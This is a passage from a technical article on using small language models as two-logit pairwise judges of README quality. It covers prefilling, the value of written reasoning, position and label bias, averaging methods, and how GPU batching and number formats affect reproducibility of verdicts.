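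Prefilling is the usual fix for a judge that starts with words other than its verdict. The program writes the beginning of the judge's answer, such as "The better README is", and reads the logits after it. With a similar phrase, Cappelletti and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid first tokens on MMLU from 9.5% to 99.3%, and its accuracy from 63.1% to 68.4%. Phi-4's share of valid tokens rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so the first token still has to be checked after prefilling. Asking in the prompt for an answer from the list of options was less dependable. It lowered Mistral-Nemo's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, while prefilling raised it to 66.0%.

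Wang and colleagues also prefill the answers of their open-weight judges when they want an immediate verdict. Villuri and colleagues consider prefilling plausible but did not test it. Prefilling makes the judge more likely to answer with a letter but gives it no further basis for choosing one, so the preference for the first text might remain.

The most direct check is to compare the two-logit score with the generated verdict on a sample. LinkedIn labels data with a softmax over "YES" and "NO". *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes how, before switching from its older method of generating the answers, the company compares both methods' agreement with reference labels. For READMEs, a few hundred pairs with human preferences would show whether the two methods differ and which one matches those preferences more often.

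### Immediate verdicts and written reasoning

When the judge writes out its reasons before its verdict, the first token no longer has to be the verdict, but the preference probability becomes less informative. This leaves open whether the reasoning makes the verdict more accurate.

Wang and colleagues compared pairwise verdicts with and without a short written explanation. They averaged the judgment probabilities over both answer orders, much as a two-logit judge would. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a verified winner, an explanation helped all three small judges and slightly hurt GPT-4o. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen3 models on the same benchmark with their built-in reasoning mode on and off. Both modes generated text with random sampling, so neither read the verdict from logits. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*,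 Subramanian (2026) made the same comparison with the newer Qwen3.5-4B on JudgeBench and LLMBar.

| Study | Judge | Test | Right without reasoning | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | RewardBench | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Prometheus-2-7B | RewardBench | 48.8% | 69.7% |
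| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | RewardBench | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | RewardBench | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RewardBench | 79.1% | 89.7% |
| Subramanian | Qwen3.5-4B | JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| Subramanian | Qwen3.5-4B | LLMBar | 67.3% | 84.7% |

The Qwen3 figures are averages of the benchmark's four categories. Reasoning helps small pairwise judges in every row, and the gain depends on the kind of comparison. Qwen3-4B rose from 77.1% to 96.1% on RewardBench's reasoning questions but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat, where it had little room to improve.

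The results conflict when the judge does something other than choose between two texts. Wang and colleagues found that explanations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% when it scored each answer separately. They recommend separate scoring without an explanation for small judges, since it was better than either pairwise method. They think an explanation commits the judge to one line of argument and removes slight preferences from its probabilities. Llama's scores were more concentrated after an explanation, which is consistent with this.

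However, they tried only one prompt per setting and asked for a short explanation, while Qwen3.5-4B used a median of 3,319 tokens in a mode trained for reasoning. The disagreement may partly reflect these different kinds of reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues tested 13 judges with the correct answer in the prompt. On mathematics, 8 of them were more accurate when they gave a verdict of at most ten tokens than when they reasoned at length, perhaps because they only had to match a number. On general questions, long reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. Across all tasks, long reasoning lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 2.4 points.

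In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) tested what written reasoning contributes. Their models could process video and were larger than most small judges. Each model had to choose between two accounts of what happened in a clip, such as the path of an object hidden under shuffled cups. Each pair of accounts came with two clips with opposite right answers, so a model had to follow the events to get both right consistently. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B got both right 9% of the time when the researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, and 100% of the time after written reasoning.

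Several controls suggest that the reasoning itself was the cause. Letting the models generate up to eight tokens gave about the same results as the direct readout. When the prompt listed the object's location after every step, the direct readout also reached 100%, so the models had been failing to combine the events. Checking whether a README's installation commands leave a working program may require similar step-by-step tracking, and an immediate verdict would then be least reliable on the errors that matter most to a reader.

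But reasoning brought no significant gain on natural video, where the models first had to find the relevant event. When one of the two statements denied that the event had happened, reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 23.5 points.

### What the reasoning costs

Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning raised the computation for Qwen3-4B by a factor of only 1.82. The time per judgment can grow much more, because a GPU can process a long prompt all at once but has to generate the reasoning token by token. In Subramanian's timings on a laptop GPU, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment with reasoning, while Kev-4B, a model of the same size that answers in one forward pass, took 0.70 seconds. At those speeds, ten thousand judgments would take about two hours with Kev-4B and thirteen and a half days with Qwen3.5-4B.

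In 2026, companies began to release "decision models" such as Kev-4B, which are trained to return probabilities for a set of options without writing text. In a small model, this training did not make up for the lack of reasoning. Kev-4B was right on 66.6% of JudgeBench pairs, about the same as Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. The 27-billion-parameter DReX-Max reached 83.7%, close to the 84.4% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without reasoning. An immediate verdict can therefore be fairly accurate, but so far the most accurate ones come from models too large to count as small judges.

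A small judge can be more accurate when it has a reference answer. Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 88.0% when GPT-5.6 solved each problem first and Kev-4B only checked whether an answer agreed with that solution. This cost $4.47 per thousand judgments, nearly all of it for GPT-5.6. Having GPT-5.6 judge with reasoning cost $6.76 per thousand and was right about 93% of the time. For a README, the reference could be a list of facts taken from the code, such as the correct installation command and the supported versions.

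Such a list would be less useful for judging the README as a whole, because there are many good ways to write one. Subramanian's results suggest the same limit. On a test of precise instruction-following with four candidate answers, Kev-4B found the best answer 28% of the time when it compared them with a reference, barely above chance, and 50% of the time when it checked each answer against a list of criteria.

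## Order of presentation and choice of labels

Because of position bias, a judge often changes its pick when the two READMEs swap places in the prompt. Judges can also have a label bias, a tendency to favour an answer token such as "A", whichever text it stands for. Most prompts call the first text A and the second B, so a judge that answers "A" too often may have either bias or both.

### Preference and lean

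For README 1, take the logit of its own letter minus the logit of the other letter. A simple model splits this difference into two parts:

$$d_{\text{first}} = q + b \qquad\qquad d_{\text{second}} = q - b$$

The first equation applies when README 1 comes first in the prompt, and the second when it comes second. The judge's preference for README 1 over README 2 is q, and its lean towards the first place is b. A negative b means a lean towards the second place. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fit this model to language-model judges, using an idea that the statisticians Davidson and Beaver published in 1977. Running the judge in both orders gives two equations for the two unknowns:

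$$q = \frac{d_{\text{first}} + d_{\text{second}}}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{d_{\text{first}} - d_{\text{second}}}{2}$$

In the earlier example, README 1 came first and the logit for "A" was 1.2 higher than for "B", giving a preference probability of 0.769. Suppose the program now swaps the READMEs, and the judge gives "A" a logit of 20.9 and "B" 20.3. README 1 is B this time, so its difference is −0.6. The judge's preference between the texts, q, is therefore 0.3, and its lean towards the first place, b, is 0.9, three times as strong. Without the lean, README 1's preference probability would be only 0.574.

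After the swap, the program has to subtract A's logit from B's. If it kept subtracting B's logit from A's, it would record +0.6 for the second run and get an average of 0.9, which is b. It would then report the position bias as a preference for README 1.

Running the judge in one order can't separate its preference from its lean. A difference of 1.2 could come from a judge with a strong preference and no lean, or from one with no preference and a lean of 1.2. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for a version of the model that also allows ties. Their parameters are half the size of q and b, so their published values must be doubled before comparison. A lean measured on a different judge can't replace a second run in the opposite order. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges and found order effects that differed in both size and direction.

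The swap removes only biases that depend on position. If a judge scores READMEs with many emojis higher, the emojis stay in the same README in both orders, so their effect becomes part of q. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, make the general point that comparisons can identify a position effect but can't separate a text's quality from a bias for or against that text.

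### Separating position from label

In the usual layout, swapping the texts moves README 1 from first place to second and also changes its letter from A to B. The lean b is therefore the sum of a position lean and a label lean. To separate them, the program also needs prompts in which the first text is B and the second is A. The four logit differences for README 1 might be:

| README 1 | Labelled A | Labelled B |
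|---|---|---|
| Shown first | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Shown second | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The average of all four runs is 0.3, the same q as before. The two runs with README 1 in first place average 0.9, and the two with it in second place average −0.3. Half the difference, 0.6, is the position lean. The columns average 0.6 and 0.0, and half that difference, 0.3, is the label lean. The two leans add up to the b of 0.9.

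The two usual prompts are enough to estimate q alone, because averaging their differences, +1.2 and −0.6, cancels both leans. This works only if the first README in the prompt is always labelled A and the second B. If README 1 remains A when it moves to second place, the differences are +1.2 and 0.0, and their average of 0.6 is twice the true preference because the label lean hasn't cancelled. This mistake is easy to make when "A" stands for system A throughout an experiment.

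Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) used all four prompts in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. Their judge, the commercial model gpt-6-luna with reasoning turned off, played a student with a given profile and chose between two tutors' answers to a question. For each prompt, they sampled four one-letter choices and converted the counts to log-odds, which are on the same scale as a logit difference. Across five groups of simulated students, the judge favoured the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 and the label A by 0.13 to 0.23.

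In the usual layout the two leans would add up to between 0.46 and 0.61 in log-odds, so a judge with no preference would choose the first answer about 61% to 65% of the time. The real leans may be larger, because four samples can't produce log-odds above 2.2, and the comparisons in which all 16 choices named the same answer, about 40% of the total, showed no lean. Reading the logits directly would avoid this limit.

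The effect of position was also less predictable than that of the labels. The log-odds correlated at about 0.9 between the two label assignments, but at only 0.65 to 0.72 between the two orders. If the budget allows only two prompts per pair, varying the order therefore seems more important than varying the labels.

That result comes from one large commercial judge, and labels may matter more to small ones. In tests by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's flip rate was much higher with the labels A and B than with X and Y. The experiment varied which letters the prompt used, not which text got which letter, so it doesn't measure whether the model favors a particular label. Still, the difference is a reason to choose the labels on a small sample before the main run and to report them.

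Scoring each README separately removes the competing text, but the order in which the scoring guide lists the scores can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring guide as a multiple-choice question, since the judge picks one of several listed scores. The study moved each score through the different positions in the list and found significant position bias in six judges on four datasets.

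### Averaging probabilities or logits

A program can combine the two orders by averaging README 1's probabilities, 0.769 and 0.354, which gives 0.561, or by averaging the logit differences and converting the result to a probability, which gives 0.574. The table shows how the two results diverge as the lean grows.

| q | b | README 1 first | README 1 second | Average of probabilities | From average logit |
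|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.769 | 0.354 | 0.561 | 0.574 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.964 | 0.063 | 0.514 | 0.574 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.948 | 0.750 | 0.849 | 0.881 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.881 |

Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities pulls the result towards 0.5 unless b or q is zero. For a single pair judged in both orders, however, the two methods always give the same winner, because README 1's average probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when its two logit differences add up to more than zero.

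With four prompts per pair, averaging the logit differences can give a different winner from averaging the probabilities. Suppose README 1 gets logit differences of +4, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0.25, which is above zero, so README 1 wins. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.27. Their average is 0.45, which is below 0.5, so README 1 loses. The results differ because one extreme logit difference can outweigh three moderate ones, while a single probability has less effect on the average because it can't exceed 1.

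The two numbers also measure different things. The average probability is how often the judge would choose README 1 if a coin toss decided the order and the program sampled the answer. The average logit estimates what the judge would do if it had no lean, and that estimate depends on the model of the lean being right. In the table's last row, the judge prefers README 2 when README 1 comes second, yet the logit method gives README 1 a probability of 0.881. That is reasonable if this judge has a lean of 3 on every pair. If its lean is usually 0.9, this pair is unusual, and the average probability of 0.631 seems safer.

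Averaging logits may be better than averaging probabilities for ranking three or more texts. Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly when b isn't zero, although the error is small when the lean is small. This hardly matters when comparing only two systems, and a program that has saved the logits can report both averages without running the model again.

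### Order effects that vary between pairs

Any two scores can be written as q + b and q − b, where q is the preference and b is the effect of order, so a single pair of scores can't show whether this additive model is correct. Averaging the scores recovers the preference only if the order shifts them by equal amounts in opposite directions. This can fail when the effect of order depends on what the texts contain.

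Suppose q is 0.3 and the general lean is 0.9, as before, but README 1 ends with clear installation steps that get extra weight when they come right before the verdict. If this adds 0.8 to the difference in the second run, that difference becomes +0.2 instead of −0.6. The average is now 0.7, and the program cannot detect that 0.4 of it came from the order. Puech and colleagues describe the same limit in their data, where averaging removes constant leans but not the disagreement specific to each comparison. All four of their prompts favoured the same answer in only 54% to 55% of comparisons.

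*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* reports the closest published measurement to one of a small two-logit judge. It used Phi-4 to compare pairs of web-page continuations, reading the next token at temperature zero. Phi-4 almost never called two continuations equally good. Over 87,958 pairs, it preferred the first text 58.1% of the time, and its judgments in the two orders agreed on 77.3% of pairs.

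These figures allow a rough test of the model. Ignoring the few ties that Phi-4 declared, they imply that it chose the first text in both orders for about 19% of pairs and the second text in both orders for about 3%. A judge with one fixed lean towards the first position would never choose the second text in both orders, so the lean must vary enough between pairs to change direction in some of them. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the figures may be quite different for two READMEs of several thousand tokens each.

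*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang et al., 2026) reports much higher reversal rates. The researchers had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, held the summaries to a common length, and showed every pair in both orders to four judges that wrote out their verdicts: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. When the judges had to name a winner, 24% to 53% of the pairs got opposite verdicts after the swap, depending on the judge and the prompt. Some of these reversals are random variation, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11% to 15% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, while GPT-4o-mini changed fewer than 3%.

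The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Similarly, when a judge compares two READMEs alongside source code, moving the code from the top of the prompt to the bottom might reverse its bias. It is therefore safer to measure b with the exact prompt of the main experiment.

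The similarity of two summaries doesn't predict whether the verdict on them will reverse. Zarei and colleagues compared the summaries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Pairs with reversed verdicts had an average similarity of 0.876, against 0.868 for the others.

Pair-specific effects do less harm to an average over many pairs, where they partly cancel. In Puech and colleagues' data, estimates of a student's general preferences, based on 24 questions, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.96 across the two orders. Estimates of how a student's preferences differed on a single question had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.87. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose order effects varied between pairs, then fitted a model that gave each judge one fixed order effect. As the standard deviation of the variation rose from 0 to 1 on the logit scale, the rank correlation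 with the true order of the systems fell only from about 0.98 to 0.93. But the simulation drew the variations at random and balanced them to average zero for each judge. If one system's READMEs always end with a section that benefits from coming last, the errors will favour that system every time, and averaging over more repositories won't cancel them.

### Keeping stable verdicts or randomising the order

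Many studies count a win only if the same text wins in both orders, instead of averaging the two. The Phi-4 study follows this rule and gives each side half a win when the orders disagree. Under the simple model, the verdict stays the same after the swap only if the preference q is larger in magnitude than the lean b. The example pair, with q = 0.3 and b = 0.9, therefore becomes a tie.

The judge's lean therefore sets the threshold for a win, and two judges with identical preferences can produce very different numbers of ties. The swap test can also change which system comes out ahead. Suppose the judge's preference is 0.5 for system A's README in eight repositories and 1.5 for system B's in the other two, and its lean is always 0.9. Averaging gives A eight wins out of ten. Under the swap test, those eight wins become ties and B keeps its two wins. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win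 rate drops from 80% to 40%.

Which answer is better depends on whether the small preferences reflect real differences in quality. If order effects vary by more than 0.5 between pairs, system A's eight narrow wins may be mostly noise, and it is right to count them as ties, as the strict rule does. The verdicts that survive the swap seem to be consistent with each other. Zarei and colleagues found that, among groups of three summaries whose three comparisons all survived, at most 1.7% were circular, with the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups met that condition. A study that uses the strict rule should at least report how many pairs the rule turned into ties.

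Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half the compute of judging it in both orders. README 1 then gets 0.769 or 0.354 with equal probability. The expected value is 0.561, the same as the average over both orders, but each individual result contains the full lean, so the method is unsuitable for deciding a single pair.

Over many pairs, the order effects mostly cancel. If all 180 repositories in the README study by Saleh and colleagues had these same two probabilities, choosing the order by coin toss would add a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points to the average preference probability. Putting each system first in exactly half of the repositories would remove most of that error. With a fixed set of repositories, judging both orders is still more precise, but it takes twice the computation. If more repositories are available, the same computation could judge twice as many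 pairs once each, which is better when results vary more between repositories than between orders.

Always showing the same system first is a poor design, and swapping the order of a few pairs doesn't fix it unless the analysis accounts for order. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges, keeping all the judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the other. A ranking method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the methods that estimated b remained stable.

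### Offering "equal" as an answer

Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which text is better. If so, letting them answer "Equal" should help. It would also show how often they see no difference, which a forced choice doesn't record. If a judge chooses A in 60% of forced verdicts, it might prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, or it might prefer A in 30%, B in 20% and see no difference in the remaining half. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these possibilities.

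In the summary study, adding an "Equal" option made complete reversals less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But judges often answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. When those cases are counted, disagreement between the orders rose in six of the eight combinations. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, complete reversals fell from 27% to 13%, while total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%.

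Offering an "Equal" option can change verdicts even when the judge almost never chooses it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet adding the option raised its reversals from 53% to 70% and its share of verdicts for the first summary from 76% to 85%. Results from prompts with and without the option therefore aren't interchangeable.

Zarei and colleagues got the most consistent results by combining an "Equal" option with written analysis. The judge first assessed each summary separately on four criteria, then chose the better summary or "Equal" on each criterion. Disagreement between the two orders was 44% to 65% lower than with the same procedure without the analysis or the "Equal" option. When the orders agreed, the judge had usually answered "Equal" both times, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The study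 had no human ratings, so its results don't establish whether people would also consider those summaries equal.

The judge writes each assessment before it sees the other summary, so a program could prepare an assessment of each README and put both assessments into the prompt of a two-logit judge. The study didn't test this. Even with both measures in place, the two orders typically disagreed in 43% of comparisons of how much important information the summaries contained, and in 4% of comparisons of fluency. The 43% figure is probably more relevant to READMEs, because their users mainly need the right information.

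## Zero temperature and repeatable judgments

The temperature setting has no effect when a language-model judge only supplies two logits, and those logits can differ slightly from one computer to another. Papers often report that a judge ran at temperature zero, but for this kind of judge that does not guarantee reproducible verdicts.

### What temperature changes

Temperature affects only how a program picks a token after the model has computed the logits. The running example's preference probability of 0.769 comes from the raw logits, so it is the same at any temperature setting. Some programs can return log-probabilities from either before or after they divide the logits by the temperature, so it helps to check which kind the software returns.

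Temperature matters if the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because every sampled word can influence the verdict. It also matters when a system writes the documentation. At temperatures above zero, the system may produce a different README on each run, and a verdict applies only to the README the judge read.

A temperature of zero isn't always available. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess AI agents' use of software tools, used three commercial models whose providers did not allow it at the time.

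### Verdicts that change at temperature zero

The 13.6% of verdicts that went against the majority in Yagubyan's study came from judges running at a temperature of 1. These verdicts were concentrated in some of the 29 questions. Each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of its 50 verdicts opposed the majority. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight other questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on ten. Yagubyan then had the models judge every pair ten more times at temperature zero. The average share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

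Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the provider's computing systems, but the study shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so its figures mix order effects with chance. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable for any given prompt, but shuffling would split its votes about evenly between the two answers. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini's votes still split evenly on one question, as such a judge's would.

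Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the order fixed and ran four commercial judges ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons. The figure was 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shuffling therefore can't be the only reason verdicts change at temperature zero. These changes had little effect on the totals, since no rerun changed whether a model beat its baseline.

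Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation before each verdict, so one different word early on could lead to a different argument. A judge that answers immediately writes no explanation that could vary in this way. *An Alternative LLM-as-a-Judge Local Pipeline for Better Stability and Batch Scaling* (Ralev, 2026) describes a local judge that labels pairs of sentences. When it generated its answer as structured text, the same pair could get different labels depending on which other pairs the GPU was processing. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead made the labels repeatable. Ralev gives no figures for the change, and the underlying probability can still shift slightly without changing the label.

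### Why the same prompt can give different logits

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000. It rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model sums thousands of products at each step, and a GPU splits these sums into parts that it computes at the same time.

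Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced most of the variation to batch size, the number of prompts the GPU processes together. For speed, the software splits sums differently at different batch sizes. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. With the same batch on the same system, a forward pass normally gives bit-for-bit identical results.

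The company, which develops AI models, asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the GPU routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version.

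The first token never changed in this experiment, which is encouraging for a judge that uses only that token. But the company compared the tokens, not their logits, and for two READMEs of similar quality, the judge's two logits could be as close as those for the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. The result matters more for the systems that write the documentation, because a README is long enough for small differences to grow. Even at temperature zero, a system may produce a different README each time, so researchers should save the texts they judged.

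Batch size can also vary on a private computer. The last batch of a dataset is often smaller than the others, and someone with a bigger GPU may choose larger batches. The result can depend on whether the software processes a long prompt all at once or in pieces, and on whether it reuses stored computation for an opening that several prompts share. vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, has a setting that makes the output independent of batch size and request order. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, this setting requires an NVIDIA GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher, roughly those released since 2020.

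Hardware and number format matter too. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many models run, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 0.83 percentage points across the combinations. The standard deviation was 0.36 points in float16, another 16-bit format, and practically zero in float32, a more precise 32-bit format. A model of similar size that reasons at length varied by 9.15 points in bfloat16 on a harder test.

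Changing the software can have the same effect. In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a user got different log-probabilities from vLLM and the Hugging Face library for the same model. The differences almost disappeared when the model ran in float32.

### How rounding changes the preference probability

Bfloat16 stores seven binary digits after the leading 1, so neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 2⁴ × 2⁻⁷, or 0.125, apart. Float16 stores ten digits and float32 stores 23. The table shows how rounding affects the running example's logits, 21.3 and 20.1, if the model first computes them exactly.

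| Format | Gap between 16 and 32 | Logit of "A" | Logit of "B" | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000002 | 21.3 | 20.1 | 0.769 |
| float16 | 0.016 | 21.297 | 20.094 | 0.769 |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 21.25 | 20.125 | 0.755 |

If both logits lie in this range, bfloat16 allows a preference probability of 0.500, 0.531 or 0.562, but nothing in between. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of one model choosing between "know" and "have". The probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. If the two words had been verdict tokens, the preference probability would have been 0.531 in the first run and 0.500 in the second, exactly one bfloat16 step apart.

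Two close logits can become exactly equal when rounded to bfloat16: 20.15 and 20.10 both become 20.125. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.1-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 mathematics problems in bfloat16 and float16. The answers differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of these the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 where the answers diverged. A judging program that chooses "A" whenever its probability is at least 0.5 gives every tie to A. The program should record a tie instead, because A is usually the README that comes first, and always choosing it adds a position bias of the program's own.

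Rounding the two logits changes their difference by at most 0.125. This moves a probability near 0.5 by up to about 0.03 and one near 0.95 by less than 0.01. Rounding inside the model adds to the error. Converting the logits to float32 afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits, so the program has to compute them in float32.

Du and colleagues tried this for the model's last step, the multiplication that produces the logits. They recomputed it in float32 only when the top two tokens were nearly tied, which raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63%. Recomputing the logits for just those two tokens worked as well as recomputing them for the whole vocabulary. A two-logit judge always needs the same two tokens, so this would add very little computation. But it can't repair errors from earlier steps, and in the study the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more. Running the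 whole model in float32 is more thorough but doubles the memory for the weights, from about 14 to 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Float16 doesn't suit every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which several of the studies above used as a judge, gave a different first token in float16 than in bfloat16 on every prompt that Du and colleagues tried. Anyone who changes a judge's number format should first compare the old and new formats on a sample of pairs.

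An overall score can hide such changes. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27% of the problems in one format and 28% in the other, but 19 of its 100 answers switched between right and wrong. A win rate could also stay almost the same while individual verdicts change. Those answers were long written solutions, so the effect should be smaller for a judge that answers with one token.

### Repeating a biased verdict

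If the model, prompt, batch and computer stay the same, a two-logit judge will normally return the same two numbers every time. Ten such runs contain no more information than one, and counting them as ten votes would make the result look far more certain than it is.

A bias repeats just as exactly, so the judge with a lean of 0.9 towards the first README will show it in every run. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared repetition with reordering for judges that score one text with a scoring guide. Averaging over ten different orders of the listed scores brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings. Repeating one order ten times achieved 8% of that improvement, while using three different orders achieved 70%.

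Raising the temperature doesn't remove the position bias either. In the same study, six open-weight judges with 9 to 120 billion parameters showed about the same bias at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Their agreement with human ratings also hardly changed, except for Qwen3.5-9B, whose correlation on short stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31. Averaging several sampled scores gave this judge finer gradations than a single whole number. A two-logit judge would gain nothing from sampling, because its preference probability already has fine gradations.

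*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports similar evidence for pairwise judging by a small model, Qwen3-4B. It measured how unstable the model's preferences were within each pair. On its harder test, the instability score was 0.378 or 0.379 at all five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

Qwen 3 8B was highly repeatable but had poor accuracy, and Tiwari (2026) found the same in two other local models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. The models scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But Llama's scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5's scores correlated at 0.340 and were 9.5 points too high. GPT-2, a very weak model, wrote the answers, so the correlations may not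 hold for modern documentation.

Yagubyan recommends taking a majority vote over repeated trials, and found that an average of 11 votes was needed to match the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability. This is useful advice for a judge that samples its verdicts, but a two-logit judge doesn't need it. The majority is only the judge's most frequent verdict, which may still be wrong.

### Changing the wording

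Another way to test a judge is to reword its instructions without changing their meaning. Yagubyan tried this on ten questions with both judges. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Each judge answered every question 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

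That is a large effect for a change that few people would think to report, but wording may not explain all of it. The step-by-step instructions could have changed how the judges worked, and some majorities were so narrow that another 20 votes with the same prompt might have reversed them.

A two-logit judge has no sampling noise, which makes the effect of prompt wording easier to test. Suppose three wordings, each averaged over both orders, give README 1 a preference of 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2 on the logit scale. Each number is repeatable, but README 1 wins with two wordings and loses with the third. The average is 0.2, and the spread suggests that the judge has no firm preference between these READMEs. Running all three wordings on a few dozen pairs would show how often the wording changes the winner. Choosing a wording after seeing which system it favours would bias the comparison.

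Telling a judge to ignore an irrelevant factor may not help. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* added an instruction to disregard the order of the scores, and the position bias stayed at 99% of its original strength. Describing the scores in running text instead of a list raised it to 121%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, lowered it to 66%, the lowest of the prompts tested.

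### What to record

To rerun a judgment, another researcher needs:

- both documents exactly as they appeared in the prompt, with the name and settings of the system that wrote each one
- the exact version of the judge, including any compression of its weights
- the complete prompt after the chat template, down to the last space, and the identifiers of the two verdict tokens
- the raw logits for both orders
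- the number format of the model and of its final step
- the type and number of GPUs, and the versions of the driver and the software
- the batch size, the padding, and whether the software reused stored work between prompts
- for a judge that reasons first, the temperature, the random seed, the token limit and the full text of its reasoning

Even with all this, a different computer may return different logits. A shift of one or two bfloat16 steps is probably rounding and should change the winner only in close pairs. If a pair's score moves from 0.95 to 0.30, a different chat template or the wrong verdict token is the more likely cause.

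## Cutting documents to fit the judge's context

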